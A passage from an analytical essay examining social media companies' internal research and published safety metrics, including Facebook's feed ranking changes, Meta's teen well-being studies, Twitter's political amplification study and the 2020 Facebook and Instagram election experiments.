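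Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo on the meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had begun as the target metric and was now a guardrail, so a fix for the side effects of pursuing MSI could be rejected if it materially reduced MSI.

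Facebook originally gave every reaction emoji a weight of five points. It had cut "angry" to 1.5 by July 2020, when staff proposed zero, and it planned that change for around October. According to the proposal, which Metz quotes, staff had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so public relations influenced the number alongside evidence about users. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content, and it eventually removed the weight on those predictions for such content entirely. Facebook took more than two years after the report on the parties to adopt a fix that its staff had been proposing in similar forms since 2019.

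Facebook disputes that MSI made society angrier. Its spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Another spokesman, Joe Osborne, told BNN Bloomberg that external research had found the platform was not a significant driver of polarisation. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, which is why Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman said MSI was no "sea change", because the feed had also counted likes, comments and shares before 2018.

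Stone's point is a good answer to anyone who blames one ranking change for the state of American politics. But the analysts had claimed only that the change rewarded publishers and parties for being more negative, and the age of America's divisions has little bearing on that. Backstrom came close to accepting their claim when he explained that Facebook changed course in 2021 because the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

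### The "bad for the world" test

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis in 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, drew more "bad for the world" answers than average. Staff built a model to predict which posts would get that answer, then tested showing fewer of them in the feed.

Gizmodo, summarising a November 2020 *New York Times* report, says that the stricter version reduced how often people visited the site and how long they spent there. Facebook launched a milder version that had less effect on those metrics. The company had therefore measured the harm with its own survey and found a way to reduce it, but applied the fix only as far as its limits on lost engagement allowed.

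A user's opinion that a post is bad for the world does not prove that it causes harm, and some users would presumably say it of any post from the other party. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have said that Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The commercial cost is uncertain too. In the older, two-year comparison of feeds with and without quality terms, users who were shown worse posts were more active at first but less active later. The visits that Facebook lost in the "bad for the world" test might also have come back. This is speculative, because the largest effects in the older test came from terms aimed at clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts.

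### Twitter's study of political amplification

In 2021 Twitter published the kind of study that companies usually keep private. When it introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed in reverse chronological order. By 2020 this holdout group included nearly two million accounts active each day. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed, to find out whose tweets the algorithm was spreading. They looked at tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany between April and August 2020.

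Their measure was

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw a party's tweets ÷ share of holdout users who saw them) − 1

so 0% means equal reach and 100% means double. Ranking amplified every major party, and in six of the seven countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, at 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common criticism of algorithms.

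The comparison between parties is more informative than any single figure, because some of each party's gain may come from people with a ranked feed reading more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate paper which found that people in the holdout saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

The right's advantage also disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. This can happen because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 10 users to 20. In one party, both politicians reach the same 10 users without ranking but 40 different users between them with it, so the party's amplification is 300%. In the other, they reach 20 different users between them without ranking and the same 20 users each with it, so the party's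 amplification is 0%.

For US news, the results depended on which company had rated the outlets. With AllSides ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes Media ratings, amplification was similar for most categories but noticeably lower for the partisan left, at 10.5%.

Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the algorithm favoured the right. They suggest that parties may use Twitter in different ways, but they did not test this. For example, a right-wing party might have written posts that drew more replies, or its supporters might have been more active. Ranking also affected the holdout group indirectly, because its members saw retweets by people whose own feeds were ranked. The researchers expected this to make their estimates too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups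 to improve its ranking over the years, so the treatment changed during the experiment. The researchers measured only what people saw, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Prevalence and the proactive rate

Companies regularly publish some safety metrics. The most prominent is prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample.

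A low prevalence can still mean a lot of exposure. Instagram puts the prevalence of content on suicide and self-injury below 0.05%. At exactly 0.05%, someone who views 10,000 items a month sees five violating ones, and 100 million such users see 500 million between them. In *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* (Motyl, Allen and colleagues, 2024), several former platform employees ask companies to publish the total number of these views, the number of people exposed and the number heavily exposed. They also want to know how much of the exposure comes from the platform's own recommendations, which prevalence does not measure.

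The *proactive rate* is easier to misread. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it is the percentage of violating content acted on that the company found before any user reported it. The rate leaves out violations that the company never acts on. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 50, 47 of which it found before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 94%, although 95% of the hateful posts are still up. If the company then removes another 100 posts because users reported them, the rate falls to 31%, even though total removals have tripled.

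*Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) gave proactive rates of over 90% for most types of violation. Internal documents from the Haugen leak contain staff estimates that Facebook was acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. These estimates are rough, since nobody can count every violation, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to fit the impression a 90% rate gives, that Facebook catches most violations.

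Meta's best argument for prevalence is that people are harmed by what they see, so counting views is more useful than counting posts. A hateful post that nobody views adds nothing to prevalence. The company can also reduce exposure by ranking a doubtful post lower, without deleting it. When Rosen, then the vice president in charge of this work, reported that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen for three quarters in a row, he credited ranking changes as well as better detection. The argument is reasonable, but it does not apply to the proactive rate.

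Since loosening its rules and enforcement in January 2025, Meta has also emphasised its efforts to avoid removing legitimate posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Here too, the choice of denominator affects how large the error rate looks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats the company's finding that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced in a quarter. People produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments in that time, so this could still be more than 100 million mistakes. The newest edition, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that roughly one enforcement action in twelve is wrong.

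The same edition describes prevalence as steady in most areas up to the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception. Its prevalence was 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 and 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In Meta's later reports, it was 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the policy change. Meta attributes the latest rise to world events and part of the earlier rise to its attempts to make fewer mistakes.

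Changes in measurement make these trends harder to interpret. Meta said that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because it had improved its reviewers' training and workflow. In March 2026 it announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to using language models for enforcement, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from better enforcement rather than the change in measurement.

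Prevalence also depends on a platform's rules. Once a company permits a certain insult, views of that insult no longer count as violations, so prevalence can stay level while users see more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, tried to avoid this problem by counting abuse directly. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's change. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

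The increase is large enough to take seriously, but the policy change coincided with a new president and a new Congress, and there was no comparison group to show how much abuse politics alone would have produced. The count also does not contradict Meta's figures, because it covers comments on a few politicians rather than views across the whole platform. Meta could test the nonprofit's explanation by applying the old rules to samples from before and after January 2025 and publishing how often people saw violations.

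## Platforms' own research on users' well-being

Besides testing product changes, companies employ researchers to ask users how a platform makes them feel. Most of what the public knows about this work concerns Meta, because Frances Haugen leaked some of it and lawsuits have since revealed more. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes 19 leaked studies related to teenagers. *Mountains of Evidence*, published by After Babel, introduces a larger online catalogue, MetasInternalResearch.org, which lists 31 studies.

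The catalogue's compilers, Haidt and Rausch, take a side in the debate, arguing in *Social Media Is Harming Young People* (2026) that the harm to adolescents is large enough to change whole populations. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs also tend to pick out the most damaging documents, and Meta replies with the most reassuring passages, so the known studies are probably not a fair sample of what the company found. Some findings may not have reached senior managers in full. MLex (2026) reports that US states showed a jury a 2023 internal chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting information on teen safety before it went to Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri.

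| Study | Participants and method | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive, 2019 | Focus groups with 40 teenagers; online survey of about 2,500 in the US and UK | Leaked slides, later released by Facebook with comments |
| Hard Life Moments, 2019 | Survey of 22,410 Instagram users in six countries | Leaked slides, later released by Facebook with comments |
| Project Daisy, 2019–20 | Randomised tests of hiding like counts | Leaked results |
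| Project Mercury, 2020 | Experiment in which people left Facebook for a week | Internal documents quoted in a plaintiffs' brief |
| Appearance comparison, 2021 | Survey of 50,590 people in ten countries | Leaked report |
| Bad experiences survey, 2021 | Survey of almost 240,000 Instagram users | Slides filed as a court exhibit |
| Body dissatisfaction, 2023–24 | Survey of 1,149 teenagers and a sample of the posts they saw | Internal summary seen by Reuters |

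### Teenagers and body image

The best-known finding comes from a slide in "Hard Life Moments" headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Instagram asked each participant about six difficulties, drawn at random from a list of 22 that included loneliness and family stress. Participants who had experienced any of them in the past 30 days then answered further questions about one, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The "one in three" is therefore a share of girls who already had body image problems. The company's public reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), reported that 22% of these girls said Instagram had made them feel better and 45.5% said it had made no difference, which leaves 32.5% who said it had made them feel worse.

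Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* adds that fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. Even with a random sample of 150, the margin of error would span about 25% to 40%. "Worse" exceeded "better" by 10.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The sample was also not random, and nobody adjusted the results for users who ignored the survey.

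These objections are sound, and they also count against some of the claims made on Haugen's behalf. According to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a letter to the US financial regulator said that 13.5% of teen girls on Instagram thought it made suicidal thoughts worse. But Raychoudhury's figures imply almost the same percentage for a much smaller group, the girls who already struggled with such thoughts. Of these girls, 38% said Instagram had made the thoughts better and 49% said it had made no difference, which leaves 13%.

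However, Facebook did not apply its objections consistently. In its comments on the slides, it insisted that the survey recorded only perceptions and could not establish what Instagram causes. That objection applies to reported benefits as much as to reported harms, yet Raychoudhury wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling", because more girls had answered "better" than "worse" on 11 of the 12 problems. For loneliness, 51% answered "better" and 13% "worse".

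The "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" has a similar problem with its denominator. According to one slide, 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers traced a desire to kill themselves to Instagram. Facebook explained in its comments that the calculation left out everyone who had no problems and everyone whose problems had all started elsewhere. Only 16 respondents said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram, which the company gives as about 1% of everyone surveyed, though the raw sample of 2,605 teenagers that Raychoudhury reports would make it 0.6%. Neither calculation gives the share of teenagers with suicidal thoughts who traced them to Instagram.

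The focus groups in that study provide even weaker evidence. Instagram had recruited most of the 40 participants because they had problems such as low self-esteem or loneliness. A slide described their complaints about anxiety and depression as "unprompted", yet the interviewers' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. Some participants may have raised the subject before the interviewer did, but the focus groups were not a neutral way to measure how common the complaint was.

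The later surveys used large samples. In the 2021 study of 50,590 people, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with that of others on Instagram, and 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the leaked documents, mentions two findings that make these figures harder to interpret. Among all users, 26% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, but 23% often or always saw posts that made them feel better. And 32% of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance in general, aside from Instagram.

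Instagram's researchers then compared the survey answers with the subjects of the posts people saw. People compared their appearance with others' more if they saw more posts about fashion, beauty and relationships, or more pictures that emphasised women's bodies. Such posts made up about a quarter of what people saw, and a third of what teenage girls saw. The researchers attributed the comparison mainly to the most-followed accounts, which supplied five posts in teenage girls' feeds for every one from a friend. An earlier focus group of 15 young women had concluded that friends' posts had more impact. Both findings may be right, because a single post from a friend could hurt more than one from a celebrity, but celebrities' posts appear more often.

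Logs are better evidence than memory of what people saw, but they do not establish whether those posts affected people's well-being. A girl who is unhappy with her body may spend longer looking at fashion posts, and engagement ranking will then show her more of them.

### Project Daisy

In Project Daisy, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts while letting users see the number on their own. The company expected the change to make teenagers less anxious about posting and to improve its reputation. One participant in the early interviews liked the idea because nobody else would notice when a post got few likes.

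From 14 November to 25 December 2019, Instagram gave the new version to 12% of its monthly users. It surveyed people before the test, in the third week and in the seventh. The table shows younger users' average answers in the seventh week, on five-point scales, as reported in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*.

| Question about the past seven days | Like counts visible | Like counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
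| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

Hiding like counts made young users compare likes less often, by about 0.14 SD, but did not make them feel any better when they looked at their feeds. With about 2,750 people in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 SD on that question, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* states that Daisy improved teenagers' well-being. This claim overstates the survey results, because it rests on young users' opinion that hidden counts would make Instagram better for them and for others. A later internal study of about 100,000 people found that Daisy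 had reduced negative social comparison by 2%.

The Daisy test may have understated the effect of a full launch. A teenager stops worrying about a low like count only if her friends cannot see it, and 88% of users still had the old version, which showed the count. This would have been less of a problem if Instagram had given Daisy to whole groups of friends, as the term "network test" in its documents suggests.

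Daisy also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0% (±0.9 percentage points) and the number of comments by about 2%. In smaller tests on Facebook in Australia, teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had never worried much about likes. The researchers recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook. They tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram, citing the enthusiasm of politicians, journalists and academics, but admitted that the findings did not strongly support a launch and that the decision was "a judgment call".

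Instagram had planned to launch Daisy in March 2020. A later document set out the option of blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as a setting that was off by default, so it did nothing for teenagers who never looked for it. The company said it made the setting optional because some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying. The survey results support that explanation, but the documents show that revenue was also a consideration.

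### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, who had earlier led online safety work at Meta, urged Instagram to ask users regularly about harm. In material he gave to the US Senate, Béjar (2023) wrote that Instagram did not adopt all of his team's recommendations but provided resources for a "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework" (BEEF). The resulting survey ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports almost 240,000 participants.

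According to the survey's slides (Instagram, 2024), respondents said whether each of five problems, drawn at random from a list of 22, had happened in the past seven days, earlier or never. Those who reported any problems answered further questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it had happened and whether they knew the person responsible.

In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The figure was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over. These totals are a poor measure of harm, because the 22 problems included seeing too many adverts and having the app crash. Answers about individual problems are more informative. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Boys were more likely than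 girls to have been bullied (14.4% against 8.6%).

The survey also included a holdout group that had not received the safety team's changes from the first half of 2021. Compared with this group, other users reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less difficulty posting, but more of them worried about how Instagram used their data. Instagram found no significant difference between the groups on the other problems it compared, although it had chosen the sample size to detect differences of one percentage point. This suggests that six months of safety work had changed little. However, the comparison may not be a fair test of work on bullying, because if Instagram persuades a bully to stop, the victims benefit whether or not they are in the holdout.

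### Why the survey and the prevalence figures differ

Meta's published figures gave a very different impression from the BEEF survey. The company's enforcement report for July to September 2021 put bullying and harassment at 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram. In the survey, 31.1% of people aged 22 to 26 said they had seen somebody bullied there in the past week, a percentage more than 500 times as large.

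Much of this gap could come from counting people instead of views. If a share p of views breaks the rules, and someone views n posts, the chance of seeing at least one bad post is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that bad posts are scattered at random. Take a user who views 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, and a prevalence of 0.055%. That user sees 1.2 violating posts in an average week and has a 69% chance of seeing at least one. Real exposure is more concentrated, so the true share of people would be lower. But the calculation shows that 0.055% of views and 31% of people could both be correct, even if users and the company agreed on what bullying was.

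The gap also exists because the two measures count different things. Meta counts content that breaks its rules, while BEEF asked whether people had seen someone insult, disrespect, threaten or exclude another person, damage their reputation or contact them inappropriately. Leaving a classmate out of a group photo can hurt without breaking any rule. For some harms, such as feeling inadequate after seeing someone's holiday picture, the company's measure is zero by definition because no rule forbids the post.

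Prevalence is also a poor measure of harm in private messages. Of the people who had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, 68.6% said it happened in a direct message or chat. Even if Meta counted such messages, a message read by one girl would add only one view to a total of billions.

According to the slides, the survey question was only "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Meta's spokesman Andy Stone objected that the survey had not defined an unwanted advance precisely. This would matter more if the survey were meant to estimate how many messages broke the rules, but it was meant to record users' experience, and the recipient is the best judge of whether an advance was unwanted. Vague wording is a bigger problem when asking about "false or misleading" posts, since respondents may apply that label to views they dislike.

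Respondents may also misremember something from last month as having happened this week, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. Only 67.5% of respondents reached the age question at the end, so the age comparisons leave out about a third of the sample. These errors could inflate the rates considerably, but they would have to be enormous for the true rate among young girls to be negligible, given that the survey found 27.4%.

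Instagram could have measured how much of the gap came from definitions by asking respondents to identify the post that upset them and having reviewers check a sample of those posts against its rules. If few of the posts broke the rules, that would have supported Béjar's view that the company was measuring the wrong thing, while a high number of violations would have pointed to poor enforcement.

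### Project Mercury

Unlike the body image studies and the BEEF survey, Project Mercury compared using a platform with leaving it. In 2020 Meta worked with Nielsen, a survey firm, on this experiment, in which people deactivated Facebook. Those who left for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to an internal document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story. The quoted passage does not give the size of the effects.

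Most public information about Mercury comes from a brief by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The brief quotes genuine company documents, but the plaintiffs chose the quotations. According to the brief, Meta stopped the work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Carrier Management (2025), which carried the same story, reports that an employee privately insisted the conclusions were valid.

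Stone later defended the decision on similar grounds. LegalReader quotes him as saying the study found only that people felt better after quitting if they "believed using Facebook was bad for them". He said Mercury was a pilot for a more complex project, designed to overcome the effect of people's expectations, and that its result showed nothing about the platform's actual effect.

The worry about expectations is legitimate because people who leave Facebook know that they have left, whereas drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is getting the treatment. People who leave after reading that Facebook causes depression may expect to feel better and so actually feel better, or they may report an improvement because they think the researchers want one.

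But Stone's observation about participants' beliefs does not prove that expectations caused the improvement. People may believe that Facebook is bad for them because they have noticed that it is. If so, we would also expect the believers to benefit most from leaving. Someone who gets headaches from red wine will probably believe that red wine causes them, and will feel better after giving it up.

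To separate these explanations, researchers could vary both what participants expect and whether they use Facebook. They would tell a random half of participants that studies have found breaks helpful and the other half that studies have found no benefit, then ask a random half of each group to leave. Suppose, as an invented example, that leaving improves mood by 0.12 SD after the encouraging message and by 0.05 SD after the discouraging one. At least 0.07 SD of the first effect would depend on what people had been told. The remaining 0.05 SD would be a better estimate of the effect of leaving itself, though it could still include the influence of beliefs that participants held before the study. It would help to ask about those beliefs beforehand, and to have the comparison group give up something else that they also expected to improve their mood.

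A platform can do better by changing the product without telling people which version they have. Instagram, for example, could show some users fewer posts about appearance, then survey them and other users months later. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between two versions of the feed. Users did not know which ranking they had, which largely kept their expectations from affecting their answers. But such a test can compare only different versions of Facebook, so it cannot measure the effect of having no Facebook at all.

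Outside deactivation studies share Mercury's flaw, which is that participants know whether they have left the platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) checked that participants had deactivated Facebook for four weeks, but the participants also knew that they had. In a trial before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues found a benefit of 0.060 SD from leaving Facebook for six weeks. That trial had a better comparison group, whose members also left for the first week, so both groups had agreed to a break and experienced one. By the end, however, only one group was still away, and participants in both groups knew whether they were.

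The small size of that effect limits how much expectations could have contributed. If the measured benefit of 0.060 SD is the sum of a real effect and an expectation effect, expectations can account for more than 0.060 SD only if leaving Facebook actually makes people feel worse, which is possible, since they may miss their friends. But attributing the whole benefit to media coverage implies that the coverage had a tiny effect on mood. The exploratory results only partly fit that explanation. The Instagram benefit came mainly from women under 25, as one might predict from public worry about young women and Instagram. But the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35, and it is less obvious why they would have had the strongest expectations.

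Meta therefore had a good reason not to treat a one-week pilot as conclusive. It had the same reason to run a larger study that controlled for expectations, which it was unusually well placed to do. Stone's account also implies that the researchers had recorded what participants believed. Meta could support his claim simply by publishing separate results for people who did not think Facebook was bad for them.

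### What dissatisfied teenagers saw

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta studied body image again, using a method that relied less on memory. In the internal study, described in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), researchers surveyed teenagers about how Instagram made them feel about their bodies. They then checked what the teenagers saw there for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, included judgements about body types or dealt with disordered eating.

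Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carried the same story, reports that 223 of the 1,149 teenagers often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Over three months, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what these teenagers saw, against 3.3% for the others. The average for the whole sample was about 4.7%, so a company that monitored only the average would have missed the difference between the two groups.

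This is stronger evidence about exposure than the earlier surveys, because researchers checked the posts themselves. Like the earlier work, it doesn't show whether the posts made teenagers dissatisfied, dissatisfied teenagers sought out the posts, or both. One of the leaked Instagram documents, a short update on eating disorders, had already warned that people who seek out such content will be served more of it over time. Even if a teenager's unhappiness came first, the company would still have to decide whether to keep showing her more of the posts she lingers on.

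Instagram could test the effect of the posts directly by showing fewer of them to a random selection of teenagers in the dissatisfied group. The study suggests that a short survey question can identify the teenagers in that group.

### TikTok and Snap

Much less is known about other companies' research, and most of what is known comes from state lawsuits, which quote internal documents selectively. Kentucky's complaint against TikTok describes tests of a reminder that appears after 60 minutes of use, in which teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. As with Daisy, the company could present the feature as a protection even though its own data showed that it did little. The complaint also quotes TikTok's research as linking compulsive use to anxiety and reduced empathy, but this was a correlation, so, like Instagram's surveys, it doesn't show which caused which.

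The best-known Snap figure comes from New Mexico's lawsuit, which quotes employees who in 2022 were discussing about 10,000 user reports of sextortion a month. In sextortion, someone threatens to release a victim's intimate pictures. These reports are good evidence that the problem was large in scale, but they leave out victims too ashamed or frightened to report it. An anonymous survey modelled on BEEF would probably reach more of them.

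## Studies run jointly by platforms and academics

In 2020, the year of Project Mercury, Meta also began the much larger US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study with outside academics, to examine how the two platforms affected that year's presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues to join them. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and more were still appearing in 2026.

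### Who controlled what

The 17 academics and Meta defined the research questions and designed the studies together, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a newsletter from a research centre where one of the academics worked. The lead academic authors had the final say on each paper's analysis and text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block any results. Meta covered the costs of the research but paid the academics nothing.

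The researchers also *preregistered* the studies, meaning they filed their planned outcomes and statistical methods with an outside registry before they had the data. This matters because a team that measures 40 attitudes can make almost any product look harmful by reporting only the two that changed, or safe by reporting only the other 38.

Meta kept control of the raw data in its 2020 US election research partnership with academics. Its researchers ran the analyses on individual users' records, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched the results appear on a shared screen. This description comes from *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who was the project's rapporteur, or independent observer. Wagner sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and had access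 to emails, drafts and governing documents.

Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it restricted which experiments the team could run. Some academics wanted to design new feeds and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta did not allow this, so the experiments mostly removed or demoted something in the existing product. We can learn from them what happens when Facebook shows posts in chronological order, for example, but not whether a better ranking formula exists.

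### Three changes to the feed

Three of the first four papers described experiments that changed people's feeds for three months around the election. One replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Another removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. It drew on 193,880 people who had agreed to take part in research, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation.

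*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which involved 23,377 Facebook users. For a random half, the researchers pushed down all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning, including non-political posts. Facebook's software estimated each user's leaning on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers classified pages and groups by their audiences' leaning.

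The table shows how each change affected the political mix of people's Facebook feeds. "Cross-cutting" sources lean the opposite way politically from the user. The figures for the chronological and no-reshares feeds come from Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

| Facebook feed | Views from like-minded sources | Views from cross-cutting sources | Significant change in affective polarisation |
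|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | None |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | None |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | None |

The chronological feed also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil content by almost half. These are shares of what people saw, and people using it saw less because they spent much less time on the platforms. If someone viewed a fifth fewer posts, a two-thirds rise in the share of untrustworthy content would increase the number of such posts by only a third.

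Without reshares, people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. This supports the suspicion Facebook's data scientists had that reshares spread misinformation. But reshares also carried accurate news, and participants who lost them knew less about current events, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for all users. Iyer's figures imply that people without reshares spent about 5% less time on Facebook, which would have been a considerable commercial cost.

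None of the three experiments significantly changed affective polarisation or disagreement over policy. Nyhan and colleagues give the most detailed limits on the size of any effect. Of their eight main measures of attitudes and beliefs, seven had estimates within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates, had an estimate of 0.056 SD in the unexpected direction, but it was less precise and not statistically significant. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on every measure. They also found no effects in 272 tests of subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy.

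These results are strong evidence against the theory that like-minded Facebook posts were rapidly polarising people. But while the experiment cut the like-minded posts the average participant saw from 143 a day to 92, it cut uncivil posts by only 1.24 a day and posts from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation by only 0.62. Most of the posts removed were probably about families, hobbies and other harmless subjects, since political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. Even if uncivil posts do polarise people, removing about one a day would probably have little effect.

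Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use, and that adding like-minded content could have a larger effect than removing it. They chose removal because they did not want to risk making participants more extreme. Interference could also have hidden part of any effect.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before the election

The study's deactivation experiment took away much more of the platform than a feed change could. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) analysed 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been using the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The comparison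 therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform.

During those five weeks, about 15–20% of the leavers still used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the reduction in use. With an 87% reduction, as in the Facebook sample, a raw difference of 0.027 SD becomes an estimated effect of 0.031 SD for someone who leaves completely.

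The researchers also had to account for testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If neither platform had any effect, 16 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time. They therefore set a stricter standard, designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the effects they called significant.

Only political participation met that standard. It fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Some of the decline is nearly automatic, since people cannot post on a platform they have left. Deactivation had no significant effect on turnout, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

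The overall score for political knowledge barely changed, but the two scores averaged to produce it moved in opposite directions. People who left Facebook were 0.098 SD worse at distinguishing real news events from invented ones. They may have become 0.042 SD better at rejecting misinformation, though this result missed the stricter standard. For instance, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. If both effects are real, Facebook made its users better informed about the news but also more likely to believe misinformation.

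Leaving Facebook also shifted reported votes away from Donald Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Joe Biden. That estimate narrowly missed the stricter standard too.

For affective polarisation, the estimated effects were −0.031 SD for leaving Facebook and −0.030 SD for leaving Instagram. Allcott and colleagues describe these as close to zero, and neither was significant after the adjustment. On the thermometer scale used earlier, with an SD of 25 points, 0.031 SD is less than one point. But they also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the estimated reduction from five weeks off Facebook equals about a year and a half of growth.

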